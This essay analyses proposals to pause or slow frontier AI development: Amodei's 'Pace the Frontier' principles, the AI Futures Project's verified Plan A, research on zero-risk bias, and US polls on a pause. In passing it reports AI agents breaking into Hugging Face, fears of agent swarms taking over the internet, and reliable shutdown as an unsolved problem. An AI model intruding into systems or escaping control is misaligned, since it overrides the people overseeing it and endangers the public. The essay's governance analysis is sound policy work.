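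The quotations are good evidence of what leading advocates want, but the opponent is invented, so the dialogue can't show how common the mistake is. Alexander also writes that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause, which is hard to reconcile with the Sanders–Casar bill. The bill seeks international agreements, but its pause would start immediately in the United States, without waiting for China.

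An opponent might also understand that the proposal is for a mutual pause but expect the campaign for it to produce a unilateral one. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a mutual pause would lower it to 4 percent, and an American pause alone would raise it to 12 percent. The campaign then lowers the expected risk only if the unilateral pause is less than three times as likely to result as the mutual one. Opponents who argue this way should estimate how likely each outcome is, and advocates can't refute them just by repeating that they asked for a mutual pause.

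### What follows if supporters are biased

Someone who overestimates how much a pause would reduce risk can still pick the best policy. A supporter might think a pause would cut the risk from 10 percent to 2, when a realistic one would cut it only to 7. If realistic licensing would leave the risk at 9 percent, the pause is still the better choice, and correcting her error would not change her vote. But if licensing would cut the risk to 6 percent, her error has led her to choose the wrong policy.

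The same correction applies to the critics' alternatives. In the comments under her essay, Belrose favored regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities, along with a liability scheme, and said such targeted measures would not have many negative side effects. Barnett was sympathetic to licensing and compulsory insurance but conceded that they were hard to judge without details. Companies can evade these rules too, and governments can administer them badly, so comparing a realistic pause with ideal licensing makes the mistake that critics attribute to pause supporters, but in favor of licensing.

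Belrose also placed the burden of proof on advocates of a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. One commenter replied that people don't usually bring a more intelligent life form to live among them either, which would put the burden on the people building AI.

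## The case for slowing down under verification

Some people who fear a catastrophe favor a verified slowdown, in which AI development continues, but more slowly and under rules that rivals can check. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slowing down, and a group of outside forecasters worked out a much stricter version.

### The petition and Amodei's first essay

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signers. SmarterX names Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg among them. In one sentence, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) describes these as tools for slowing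 AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

The sentence leaves out how much development should slow, who would verify the slowdown, and what would justify a longer stop. People with very different views could sign it, so the signatures are weak evidence of how much risk the signers would accept.

AI companies turned to the government because none wanted to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each person does better by defecting. All the companies might prefer a slower race, but the first to slow down would lose ground.

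In September, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Belrose had used much the same argument against a pause. Amodei now favored slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He also thought that models had become worth studying, and that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

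He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would admit embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee, to verify that it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same in a reply quoted by Reece (2026) in *Pacing the frontier*.

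### Five principles and a waiting period

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or organizations they license would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
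3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work. It also postponed pretraining of its next model (the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data) from November to January at the earliest. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest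 frontier model to address security*.

The fifth principle amounts to a conditional pause, since it would stop development while safety lagged behind. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about present methods, a regulator who applied it strictly would enforce something close to a halt. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely, but that promise relies on the company's own judgment.

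Regulators might not judge much better. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports giving the government power to block models, but thinks its decisions would be contested because the science of risk assessment is too immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could probably check such a cap more easily than a claim that a model is safe, though it would slow safe and dangerous work alike.

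### How much time the delays would buy

Lifland's group used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these delays. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the same period, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These are all middle estimates from wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last is slightly too low.

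The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) does a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that unstoppable AI is six model generations away, so six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. He generously assumes that AI makes no progress during the waits. In practice, researchers could keep working with the previous model, which may be one reason Lifland's figures are lower.

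The proposed legal wait would gain 360 to 540 days by Häggström's method, enough to reach the lower end of the year or two that Amodei wanted, but less than half a year by Lifland's. The value of a waiting period therefore depends heavily on how much companies can do with their older models while they wait.

Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Slowing down for an extra year or two would use up that lead, unless China slowed down too or export controls widened the gap. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, which probably requires an agreement with China.

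### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, its proposal for such an agreement, in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of the plan, describes rapid progress in the early 2030s, then a pause in the middle of the decade, when models reach the level of human geniuses. Researchers would use the pause to work on alignment before anyone deployed millions of such systems. This resembles the "surgical pause" that Alexander described, except that inspectors would already be in place when it began.

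The two governments would check each other, tracking 98.5 percent of AI chips through audited sites with verification technology that would take one or two years to develop. The plan assumes people would need about ten years to assemble large amounts of computing power that nobody can track. Companies would publish all their research, and dozens would catch up with the leaders. Each country would also keep its newest computers where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed, so a government that cheated would risk losing the advantage it hoped to gain.

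People would still have to interpret what the inspectors found. A discrepancy in a chip count might be a clerical error or the first sign of a secret project. Because each side could destroy the other's computers, mistaking either one for the other could do serious damage.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent if governments carry out a ten-year version of the plan well. The author thinks a crude slowdown, with harsh compute caps and no exceptions for safety research, is probably better than nothing but not "robustly good". It could waste political support and the lead over rivals, and leave more computing power available for a sudden jump later. The author sees a bigger difference between a well-managed slowdown and a crude one than between a crude one and none.

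The 95 percent figure, like MIRI's "low" risk ratings for a halt, applies to a world where the plan has been adopted and works. If governments have a 10 percent chance of carrying out Plan A well, and the chance of a great future is otherwise 50 percent, the overall chance of a great future is 54.5 percent.

Lifland, who helped write Plan A, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. He thinks a pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind, while trying to slow China down. Zero-risk bias does not explain his support, because he values the pause as a way to get an agreement and has a plan in case it fails.

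### Whether admitting some risk avoids the bias

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small with the right choices. He therefore does not believe that his own proposal eliminates the risk. He may still have misjudged the risk that remains, and "very small" is too vague to compare with the risk under a halt.

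His claim is also conditional, because the risk becomes very small only if people make the right choices and those choices are enough. Suppose the five principles have a 70 percent chance of working, and the risk of catastrophe is 1 percent if they work and 30 percent if they fail. The overall risk is then 9.7 percent. Someone who remembered only the 1 percent would make the same kind of mistake as a pause supporter who forgets about evasion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risk acceptable.

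Whether a slowdown accepts more risk than a halt depends on what a halt would achieve. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If he is right about that, a failed halt could leave more total risk than a slowdown. But he also cites AI's benefits, which he believes could include cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone might reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk for the sake of those cures, but that trade needs its own defense, including some idea of how much extra risk would be too much.

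### Objections from both sides

Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first understood Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that figure to 85 after reading the November essay. He thinks the only safe response is to stop.

Slowing AI development does help if it lets developers detect danger in time to stop. Amodei's evaluators and alignment research are meant to make that possible. Yet he acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, as reported in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (Olson, 2026). An embedded evaluator can confirm that a company waited 60 days, but would find it much harder to tell how the company's model would behave with more power. This is the best objection to relying on verification. It also applies to Plan A, though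 Plan A would give researchers years longer to solve the problem.

Critics also doubt that Anthropic is slowing down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will get its competitors to adopt them, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's practices are, in his view, woefully inadequate.

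Opponents of regulation object to the proposals for the opposite reason. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dissented from the September plan, and officials in Washington called it a hoax, according to Parekh. Huang has a commercial interest too, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. Amodei answers the charge that domestic rules would help China catch up by arguing that the United States can restrain China in other ways. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off remote access to data centers, and protect American models from theft and copying. These measures might preserve the lead during a slowdown of a few months, but they would do less to stop a determined Chinese program over many years.

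Another worry is that safety rules protect established companies from new competitors, who can less easily afford audits and resident inspectors. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which spares small firms until they become serious rivals. He also opposes using federal law to stop states from passing stricter laws, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would be unlikely to ask for either.

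Still, a slowdown that binds everyone tends to preserve the existing order, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed one. The September essay promises time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares, which raised $81 billion on November 19 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the second essay, so investors evidently did not expect the promised delays to cost much.

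Karpf also objected that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November principles partly meet this objection by giving the government power to block models. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves, because one defector could endanger the public. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

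The companies' interest in these rules is a reason to check their details, but it does not make the rules wrong. Plan A is harder to explain as self-interest, because the leading companies would have to give up their secrets and their lead, a far greater sacrifice than six weeks.

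## Whether people pay extra for zero risk

The claim that supporters overvalue a pause draws on experiments in which people valued eliminating a risk more than an equally large reduction that left some risk. The experiments were about insecticide, landfills, vaccines and small sums of money, not AI. Several found a strong preference for zero risk, but the preference varied with the task and the wording, and some recent work on gambles suggests the opposite.

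### The last five injuries

Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987), in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, surveyed more than 1,500 shoppers at a mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. Interviewers showed each shopper a realistic bottle of a fictitious product, either an insecticide at $10 or a toilet bowl cleaner at $2. They explained that it caused 15 injuries of each of two kinds for every 10,000 bottles, and asked how much more the shopper would pay for an equally effective version that caused fewer. The average answers imply these values for each successive cut in both risks:

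| Injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles | Insecticide, no young children | Insecticide, young children | Cleaner, no young children | Cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| From 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| From 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

Standard economic theory predicts that each further cut in risk is worth a little less than the one before, partly because the buyer has less money left. The second cut fits that prediction, but the last is worth four to eleven times as much as the second, even though it prevents the same number of injuries. In every group, at least 59 percent of shoppers valued the last cut more than the second, and no more than 11 percent valued it less.

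Zero-risk bias requires accepting a higher total risk, so a premium for zero isn't enough to show it. Other answers from the same survey come closer to showing it. Shoppers without young children would pay $2.05 to eliminate inhalation poisonings from the insecticide while skin poisonings stayed at 15, or $1.85 to eliminate skin poisonings while inhalation poisonings stayed at 15. Yet they would pay only $1.37 to cut both from 15 to 5, which prevents 20 injuries instead of 15. Dreading one injury far more than the other could explain only one of the two higher prices. Parents of young children showed the same pattern for the insecticide, and people without young children showed it for the cleaner, though only by a few cents.

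Shoppers did not pay a premium for eliminating both insecticide risks together. They offered $3.78 to eliminate both at once, about the same as the $3.90 total of the separate prices for each risk. Eliminating one risk apparently appealed to them even when the other remained, and a law that stops only one country's laboratories would similarly remove one part of a danger and leave the rest.

Viscusi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the premium. Eliminating a risk also eliminates the worry about it, which is a real benefit. People may overestimate small risks and so think that removing all 15 injuries prevents more than 15. Or they may weigh probabilities as prospect theory describes. In this account of how people choose under risk, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people give too much weight to small probabilities but no weight to a probability of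 zero.

If people pay extra for zero risk because they overestimate the danger, better information could correct the overestimate. People who pay for peace of mind get it if the product really is safe, but an AI pause with gaps would give them peace of mind only as long as they didn't think about the gaps.

The pattern of answers is more informative than the dollar amounts. Nobody in the survey spent any money, and the researchers caution that they did not design it to estimate how much the public as a whole would pay.

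### Two landfills

Choosing between public policies is closer to the AI question than choosing a toilet cleaner. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, mailed a questionnaire to legislators, judges, environmentalists, economists, experts on hazardous waste, and heads of oil and chemical companies. More than 400 people replied. One problem described two cities with leaking landfills, where a limited budget could reduce the yearly number of cancer cases in three ways:

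| Option | Larger city | Smaller city | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean both landfills partially | 8 to 4 | 4 to 2 | 6 |
| Clean the smaller city's landfill completely | 8 to 6, or 8 to 7 | 4 to 0 | 6, or 5 |
| Concentrate on the larger city | 8 to 3 | 4 to 3 | 6 |

Half the respondents saw a version in which complete cleanup prevented as many cases as the other options, and 18 percent of them ranked it best. The other half saw a version in which it prevented one case fewer, and 11 percent of them still ranked it best. Baron and colleagues defined the bias as not ranking complete cleanup last in this second version, and 42 percent of the group showed it.

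The 42 percent figure may overstate the preference for zero risk, because some of these answers may reflect carelessness. A person who ranked the three options at random would fail to put complete cleanup last two times in three. The 11 percent who ranked complete cleanup first, though it was the worst option, are better evidence, but they are a small minority. On the other hand, the answers may understate the appeal of zero risk. Both cities start with 4 cancer cases per million people, and complete cleanup would leave one with none and the other with 3 or 3.5 per million. Anyone who disliked that inequality had a reason to avoid the zero-risk option.

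Legislators, judges and environmentalists showed the bias most often, and economists and waste experts least often. That is a little worrying for AI policy, since legislators would vote on a ban. However, fewer than one in ten legislators who received the questionnaire returned it. Baron and colleagues also warn that a mailed questionnaire cannot establish why people answered as they did.

Some voters may want to stop American AI companies first because they think those companies should answer for the danger they create, whether or not any risk reaches zero. In their survey, 51 percent preferred that a company clean up its own harmless waste rather than spend the same money cleaning up dangerous waste that a defunct company had left near a growing town. These respondents apparently cared about who was responsible as well as how much harm the money would prevent.

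The psychologist Elisabeth Schneider and her colleagues examined how much zero-risk bias depends on the way it is measured. In four studies, published in Zeitschrift für Psychologie (2017), they compared questionnaires with behavioral tasks, and forced choices with tasks in which people could divide resources as they liked. The bias appeared with every method, but more often in abstract tasks than concrete ones. People seemed to find a zero-risk strategy appropriate for urns in a gambling game but less so for patients in a health scenario, where fairness influenced their choices.

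People who chose zero risk in one task were also no more likely to choose it in another. A preference for zero risk may therefore not be a consistent personal trait, which makes it hard to argue that pause supporters are people prone to it. The studies don't indicate whether the bias would apply to AI. A pause is an abstract policy, which might encourage the bias, but the risk it addresses falls on people, which might discourage it.

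### Complete protection against part of the danger

In the early 1980s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein devised a vaccine problem that is closer to a national pause. In the problem, a vaccine lowers a person's chance of catching a disease from 20 percent to 10 percent. It can be described as working in half of all cases, or as protecting completely against one of the two equally common strains that cause the disease and not at all against the other. The overall protection is the same, but more people wanted the vaccine when they read the second description.

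This is pseudocertainty. The protection is certain only if the person meets the right strain, but people seem to respond to the word "completely" without allowing for that condition. Li's *100% of anything looks good* reports a similar preference among 470 people. They preferred a vaccine that was 100 percent effective against the viruses that cause 70 percent of cancer cases to one that was 70 percent effective against the viruses that cause all of them. Either vaccine prevents 70 percent of cases.

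A law that completely stops one country's laboratories has the same structure. Suppose the world faces a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, with 5 points from American laboratories and 5 from everyone else. An American ban that worked perfectly and pushed no work abroad would leave a 5 percent risk, as would an international rule that halved the risk from every laboratory. If voters respond as the vaccine subjects did, they will prefer the ban to the rule, and they will like the ban more when it is described as "a complete stop to superintelligence in America" than as "a law that halves the world's risk".

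The real choice is less favorable to the ban because developers can evade a ban or move their work abroad, and the vaccine problem has no equivalent. If such moves raised the risk from everyone else to 6 points, the ban would leave more total risk than the international rule, but the ban's supporters could still truthfully call it a complete stop at home.

An international rule might also be described as "100 percent", since it would cover every laboratory. In a second study, with 129 people, Li found that a vaccine with complete coverage also appealed to people, even if it was only partly effective. But Silverstein, Bjälkebring and colleagues (2019), in *Numeracy, Pseudocertainty, and the 100% Effect*, found no evidence that a figure of 100 percent attracted people apart from pseudocertainty. If they are right, describing a rule as worldwide would not make up for its removing only part of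 the risk.

Their three studies, with 227, 435 and 285 participants, also tested ways of reducing the effect. A sentence stating the vaccine's overall effectiveness reduced it among people who were good with numbers. A pictograph reduced it regardless of numerical ability. At least some of the preference therefore comes from not multiplying the two percentages, and people revise it when someone does the multiplication for them. A supporter of a national pause who changed her mind after seeing the total risk would originally have made this kind of mistake.

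### Insurance that might not pay

People who do notice that a guarantee is incomplete may overreact. In 1997 Peter Wakker, Richard Thaler and Amos Tversky studied probabilistic insurance, a policy with a small chance that the insurer will not reimburse a loss. The people they surveyed wanted more than 20 percent off the premium to accept a 1 percent chance of not being paid. On a $1,000 premium, that is a discount of over $200, while standard theory suggests one close to $10.

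Prospect theory can explain this the same way it explains the premium for zero risk, by the extra weight people give to small probabilities. Suppose someone treats a 10 percent risk of catastrophe as if it were 18 percent and a 5 percent risk as if it were 12 percent, but gives zero risk no weight. A leaky pause lowers the risk from 10 to 5 percent. If she overlooks the leaks, she thinks the pause eliminates the risk and values it at 18 points. If she notices them, she values it at only 6. The leaks should halve the pause's value, but they lower her valuation by two thirds.

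A preference for zero risk can raise or lower support for a pause, depending on whether people think anyone could cheat. A supporter who ignores the possibility of cheating and an opponent who calls a pause pointless because somebody might cheat could both be overvaluing the difference between a small risk and none.

How much this affects the choice of policy depends on the alternatives. Suppose the pause would leave a 5 percent risk and strict licensing 6 percent. Someone who sees this will rank the pause slightly higher because it leaves less risk, but neither option gets the premium for reaching zero, so she will be too reluctant to make sacrifices for either. Someone who thinks the pause leaves no risk will prefer it for that reason alone, and the premium will make her willing to give up more for it, such as medical advances or a lead over China.

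The Greensboro shoppers responded to added risk much as people respond to unreliable insurance. Viscusi and colleagues asked them what discount they would want on a product that caused 16 injuries of each kind per 10,000 bottles instead of 15. Depending on the product and the household, between 62 and 77 percent refused to buy it at any discount. Parents who did name a discount wanted about six to nine times as much per additional injury as parents would pay to prevent one.

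These shoppers were rejecting an increase in a risk they already bore, not an incomplete remedy, but their answers suggest that the starting point matters a great deal. An incomplete pause that cuts the risk from 10 to 5 percent may be welcome to people who compare it with today's AI race, but unacceptable to people who compare it with the complete halt they had hoped for.

Tasche, Kao and LaGrange, writing for the behavioral design organization ideas42, suggest that something like this happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. Headlines about vaccines that were 95 percent effective may have reminded people that they could still get sick. This is a conjecture, not an experimental finding, and they recommend describing the benefits in less probabilistic terms. Advocates of a pause who took that advice would avoid making the pause seem less valuable, but would encourage the belief that it removes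 the risk.

### Doubts about the certainty effect

Much of the evidence that people overvalue certainty comes from gambles based on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. In one version, people choose between $100 million for sure and a 98 percent chance of $500 million, and many take the sure payment. When the same people choose between a 1 percent chance of $100 million and a 0.98 percent chance of $500 million, many prefer the larger prize. The second choice only divides both chances of winning by 100, so under standard theory their preference should not change. The usual explanation is that certainty made the first $100 million especially attractive.

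The sure payment is also the only one of the four options that cannot leave a person with nothing, so people may choose it to avoid getting nothing rather than because it is certain. *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty or Aversion to Zero?* (Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher, 2020) separated these two explanations. Each of 96 people made six choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Both lotteries had an 89 percent chance of paying the same amount, which varied from choice to choice between $0 and $20. The remaining 11 percent chance paid $8 in the safer lottery. The riskier lottery split it into a 10 percent chance of $10 and a 1 percent chance of nothing.

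When the shared amount was $8, the safer lottery paid $8 for certain. A person drawn to certainty would choose the safer lottery only then. A person who hated getting nothing would choose it every time except when the shared amount was $0, because then both lotteries could pay nothing. Nobody followed the first pattern, and thirteen people, or 14 percent, followed the second, which Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues call the zero effect. About half the participants chose as standard theory predicts.

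In this experiment, "zero" means receiving no payment rather than facing no risk. The distinction matters for a pause because if people dislike any chance of the worst outcome, they will still pay extra to remove the last chance of catastrophe, whether or not they value certainty for its own sake. The experiment is therefore a stronger objection to the usual explanation of the premium than to the premium itself. Receiving nothing in a laboratory is also very different from human extinction, and most participants did not show the zero effect even in the laboratory.

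A University of Liverpool working paper by Jain and Nielsen (2024), *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, is harder to reconcile with the usual account. They point out that experimenters have usually picked a sure payment that most people would prefer to the gamble, which gave the certainty effect more opportunity to appear than its opposite. They compared a sure $20 with 45 lotteries spread evenly over the possible combinations of $10, $20 and $30. They then added the same chance of another outcome, often the lowest prize, to both options and looked for people who switched their choice.

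People who had preferred the sure $20 switched to the riskier option 15 percent of the time. People who had preferred the risky lottery switched to the safer option almost 40 percent of the time, which is the reverse certainty effect. The result held when Jain and Nielsen lowered the smallest prize from $10 to $0, and when they replaced the sure $20 with a 90 percent chance of it.

A pause whose only remaining risk comes from developers it does not bind has a similar structure, since those developers add a chance of catastrophe whether or not the pause goes ahead. The certainty effect implies that this background risk would lead some people who would have supported a perfect pause to reject this one, while the reverse effect implies that others would switch from rejection to support. Choices between gambles over $10 and $30 suggest that the second group could be larger, but they are weak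 evidence of how people would vote on superintelligence.

Other studies suggest that the certainty effect is real but depends on the setting. In *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, DeKay, Schley and colleagues report seven studies with 2,391 people. The effect shrank, but did not disappear, when a choice would play out many times instead of once. Humanity would not get to repeat a gamble with extinction, so the single choices, where the effect is larger, are the closer comparison.

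The effect may also have less to do with risk than psychologists assumed. In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) broke up guaranteed payments so that they looked like lotteries, and people misjudged them much as they misjudged real lotteries. He attributes much of the behavior to mistakes in handling complexity. That fits the success of the pictographs, which simplified the vaccine problem without changing the risk. The psychologists Raue and Schneider similarly describe choosing zero risk as a shortcut that spares people from weighing statistics, and people judging AI policy have plenty of reason to want such a shortcut.

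### From household risks to AI

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told people the probabilities. Nobody can do that for AI, where estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from a few percent to more than 90. Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) note in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* that people find uncertain future risks hard to think through, even for household hazards. A person who cannot tell whether the risk is 5 percent or 50 cannot easily decide what a reduction is worth, and she might prefer a halt because its value seems to depend less on which figure is right. That preference would be closer to choosing a robust option than to zero-risk bias.

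The size of the risk also matters, because prospect theory predicts that people overreact to changes in probability near zero and near certainty, and underreact to changes in between. Someone who puts the present danger at 10 percent would therefore tend to overvalue the last few points of reduction from a nearly perfect pause. But if she puts it at 90 percent and a pause would lower it to 40, much of the reduction is in the middle of the range, and the theory predicts that she will undervalue it. Many of the most committed advocates of a halt start from a high estimate like this one.

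The experiments differ from AI pauses mainly in that the experimenters could offer zero risk. A shopper who paid extra for a harmless insecticide would have received one in the hypothetical purchase. A pause that some developers evade never eliminates all risk, so its supporters can place extra value on it for doing so only if they mistakenly believe it does. Otherwise, they must be placing the extra value on eliminating one part of the danger, such as the risk from domestic laboratories, as shoppers did when they paid to eliminate one injury and left the other. The experiments make both mistakes plausible, but they cannot establish how many supporters make either one.

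An experiment on AI could measure this by borrowing the design of the vaccine studies. Researchers would tell one group that a pause stops all advanced AI development in the United States. They would tell a second group the same, but add that the world's risk would fall only from 10 percent to 6 because work would continue elsewhere. Both groups would then choose between the pause and a licensing system that lowered the world's risk to 5 percent at the same cost. If the pause was much more popular in the first group, many of its supporters there had probably overlooked the remaining risk. Anyone in the second group who accepted the figures and still chose the pause might be showing zero-risk bias. The researchers would have to ask why, though, since some might want American companies to eliminate the risk they themselves create.

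## What supporters think a pause would achieve

Pollsters have often asked Americans whether they want to pause or restrict AI, but have rarely asked what they think a pause would do. Most evidence about the public's beliefs is therefore indirect, such as how answers change when a question mentions China or offers another policy. Campaigners' beliefs are easier to study because some have published lists of ways a pause could fail.

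### Polls about a pause

In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25 percent opposed one. YouGov polls had put support at 58 to 61 percent, and Rethink's researchers thought their more neutral wording might explain the difference.

Newer polls show more support, though they ask about different kinds of pause. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults, which the polling company ran from July 30 to August 4, 2025, and sponsored itself. Sixty-seven percent favored a temporary pause, 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent were unsure. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed the pause, that it would apply to AI able to outperform humans at most tasks, and that it would last "until stronger regulations are in place".

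*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 adults from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. In the survey, conducted from September 29 to October 5, 2025, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported the bill's combination of a pause and a permanent ban, including 63 percent of Republicans, and that 25 percent opposed it.

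Academic researchers have used blunter wording. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with statements such as "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans". Another statement proposed a global ban on data centers large enough to train such systems.

Neither these statements nor Verasight's question mentions rivals, enforcement or cost. A person can agree while imagining a pause that everyone obeys, one that half the world ignores, or nothing in particular, and many people may imagine nothing in particular. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organization launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate. Half of them said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among the 13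 issues they said they cared about. Voters who give AI so little attention probably don't have a settled view of how many developers would evade a pause.

### "Guaranteed" and "proven safe"

Other polls include certainty in the wording of the question. The AI Policy Institute, which researches and conducts polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, using online panels that people choose to join. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reports that 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 percent disagreed.

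The question did not specify how the switch would work, and the institute acknowledges that researchers still consider reliable shutdown an unsolved problem. The 86 percent figure therefore shows that people would like a guarantee, not that they think anyone can provide one. Respondents also had little reason to reject the guarantee, since the question mentioned no drawbacks.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, being "proven safe" is the condition for ending the pause, so supporters need not believe that the pause itself removes the danger. They may believe that the danger will be gone by the time the pause ends, which is a different mistake if the proof never arrives or governments lose patience. Similarly, Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports that 79 percent of voters want companies to prove their systems are safe before release. Few people would object to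 that unless they thought proof was impossible or too expensive.

It isn't clear that such words raise support much. Verasight's proposed pause, which didn't promise safety, got 67 percent support, and the Future of Life Institute's pause until safety is proven got 64 percent. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84 percent agreed that Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control of AI, almost as many as wanted the guaranteed switch. But these are different questions, and some went to different samples, which could easily hide an effect of the wording. To test for one, a pollster would have to show randomly chosen groups the same proposal with and without the word "guaranteed".

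### Rivals and costs

Some polls do mention a drawback of stricter rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) describes a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, conducted from April 3 to 7, 2026. A majority preferred stricter AI regulation even if the United States might lose its lead over China as a result. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about eight in ten registered voters chose careful development to manage risks over rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In the Demand Progress poll, 57 percent wanted more government oversight even if AI progress slowed.

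None of these questions was about a pause, and voters do care about American leadership in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of 2,000 adults rated its importance at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 percent called it extremely or very important. The lower figure may partly reflect a stricter cutoff, since a person who answers 6 out of 10 might not say "very important".

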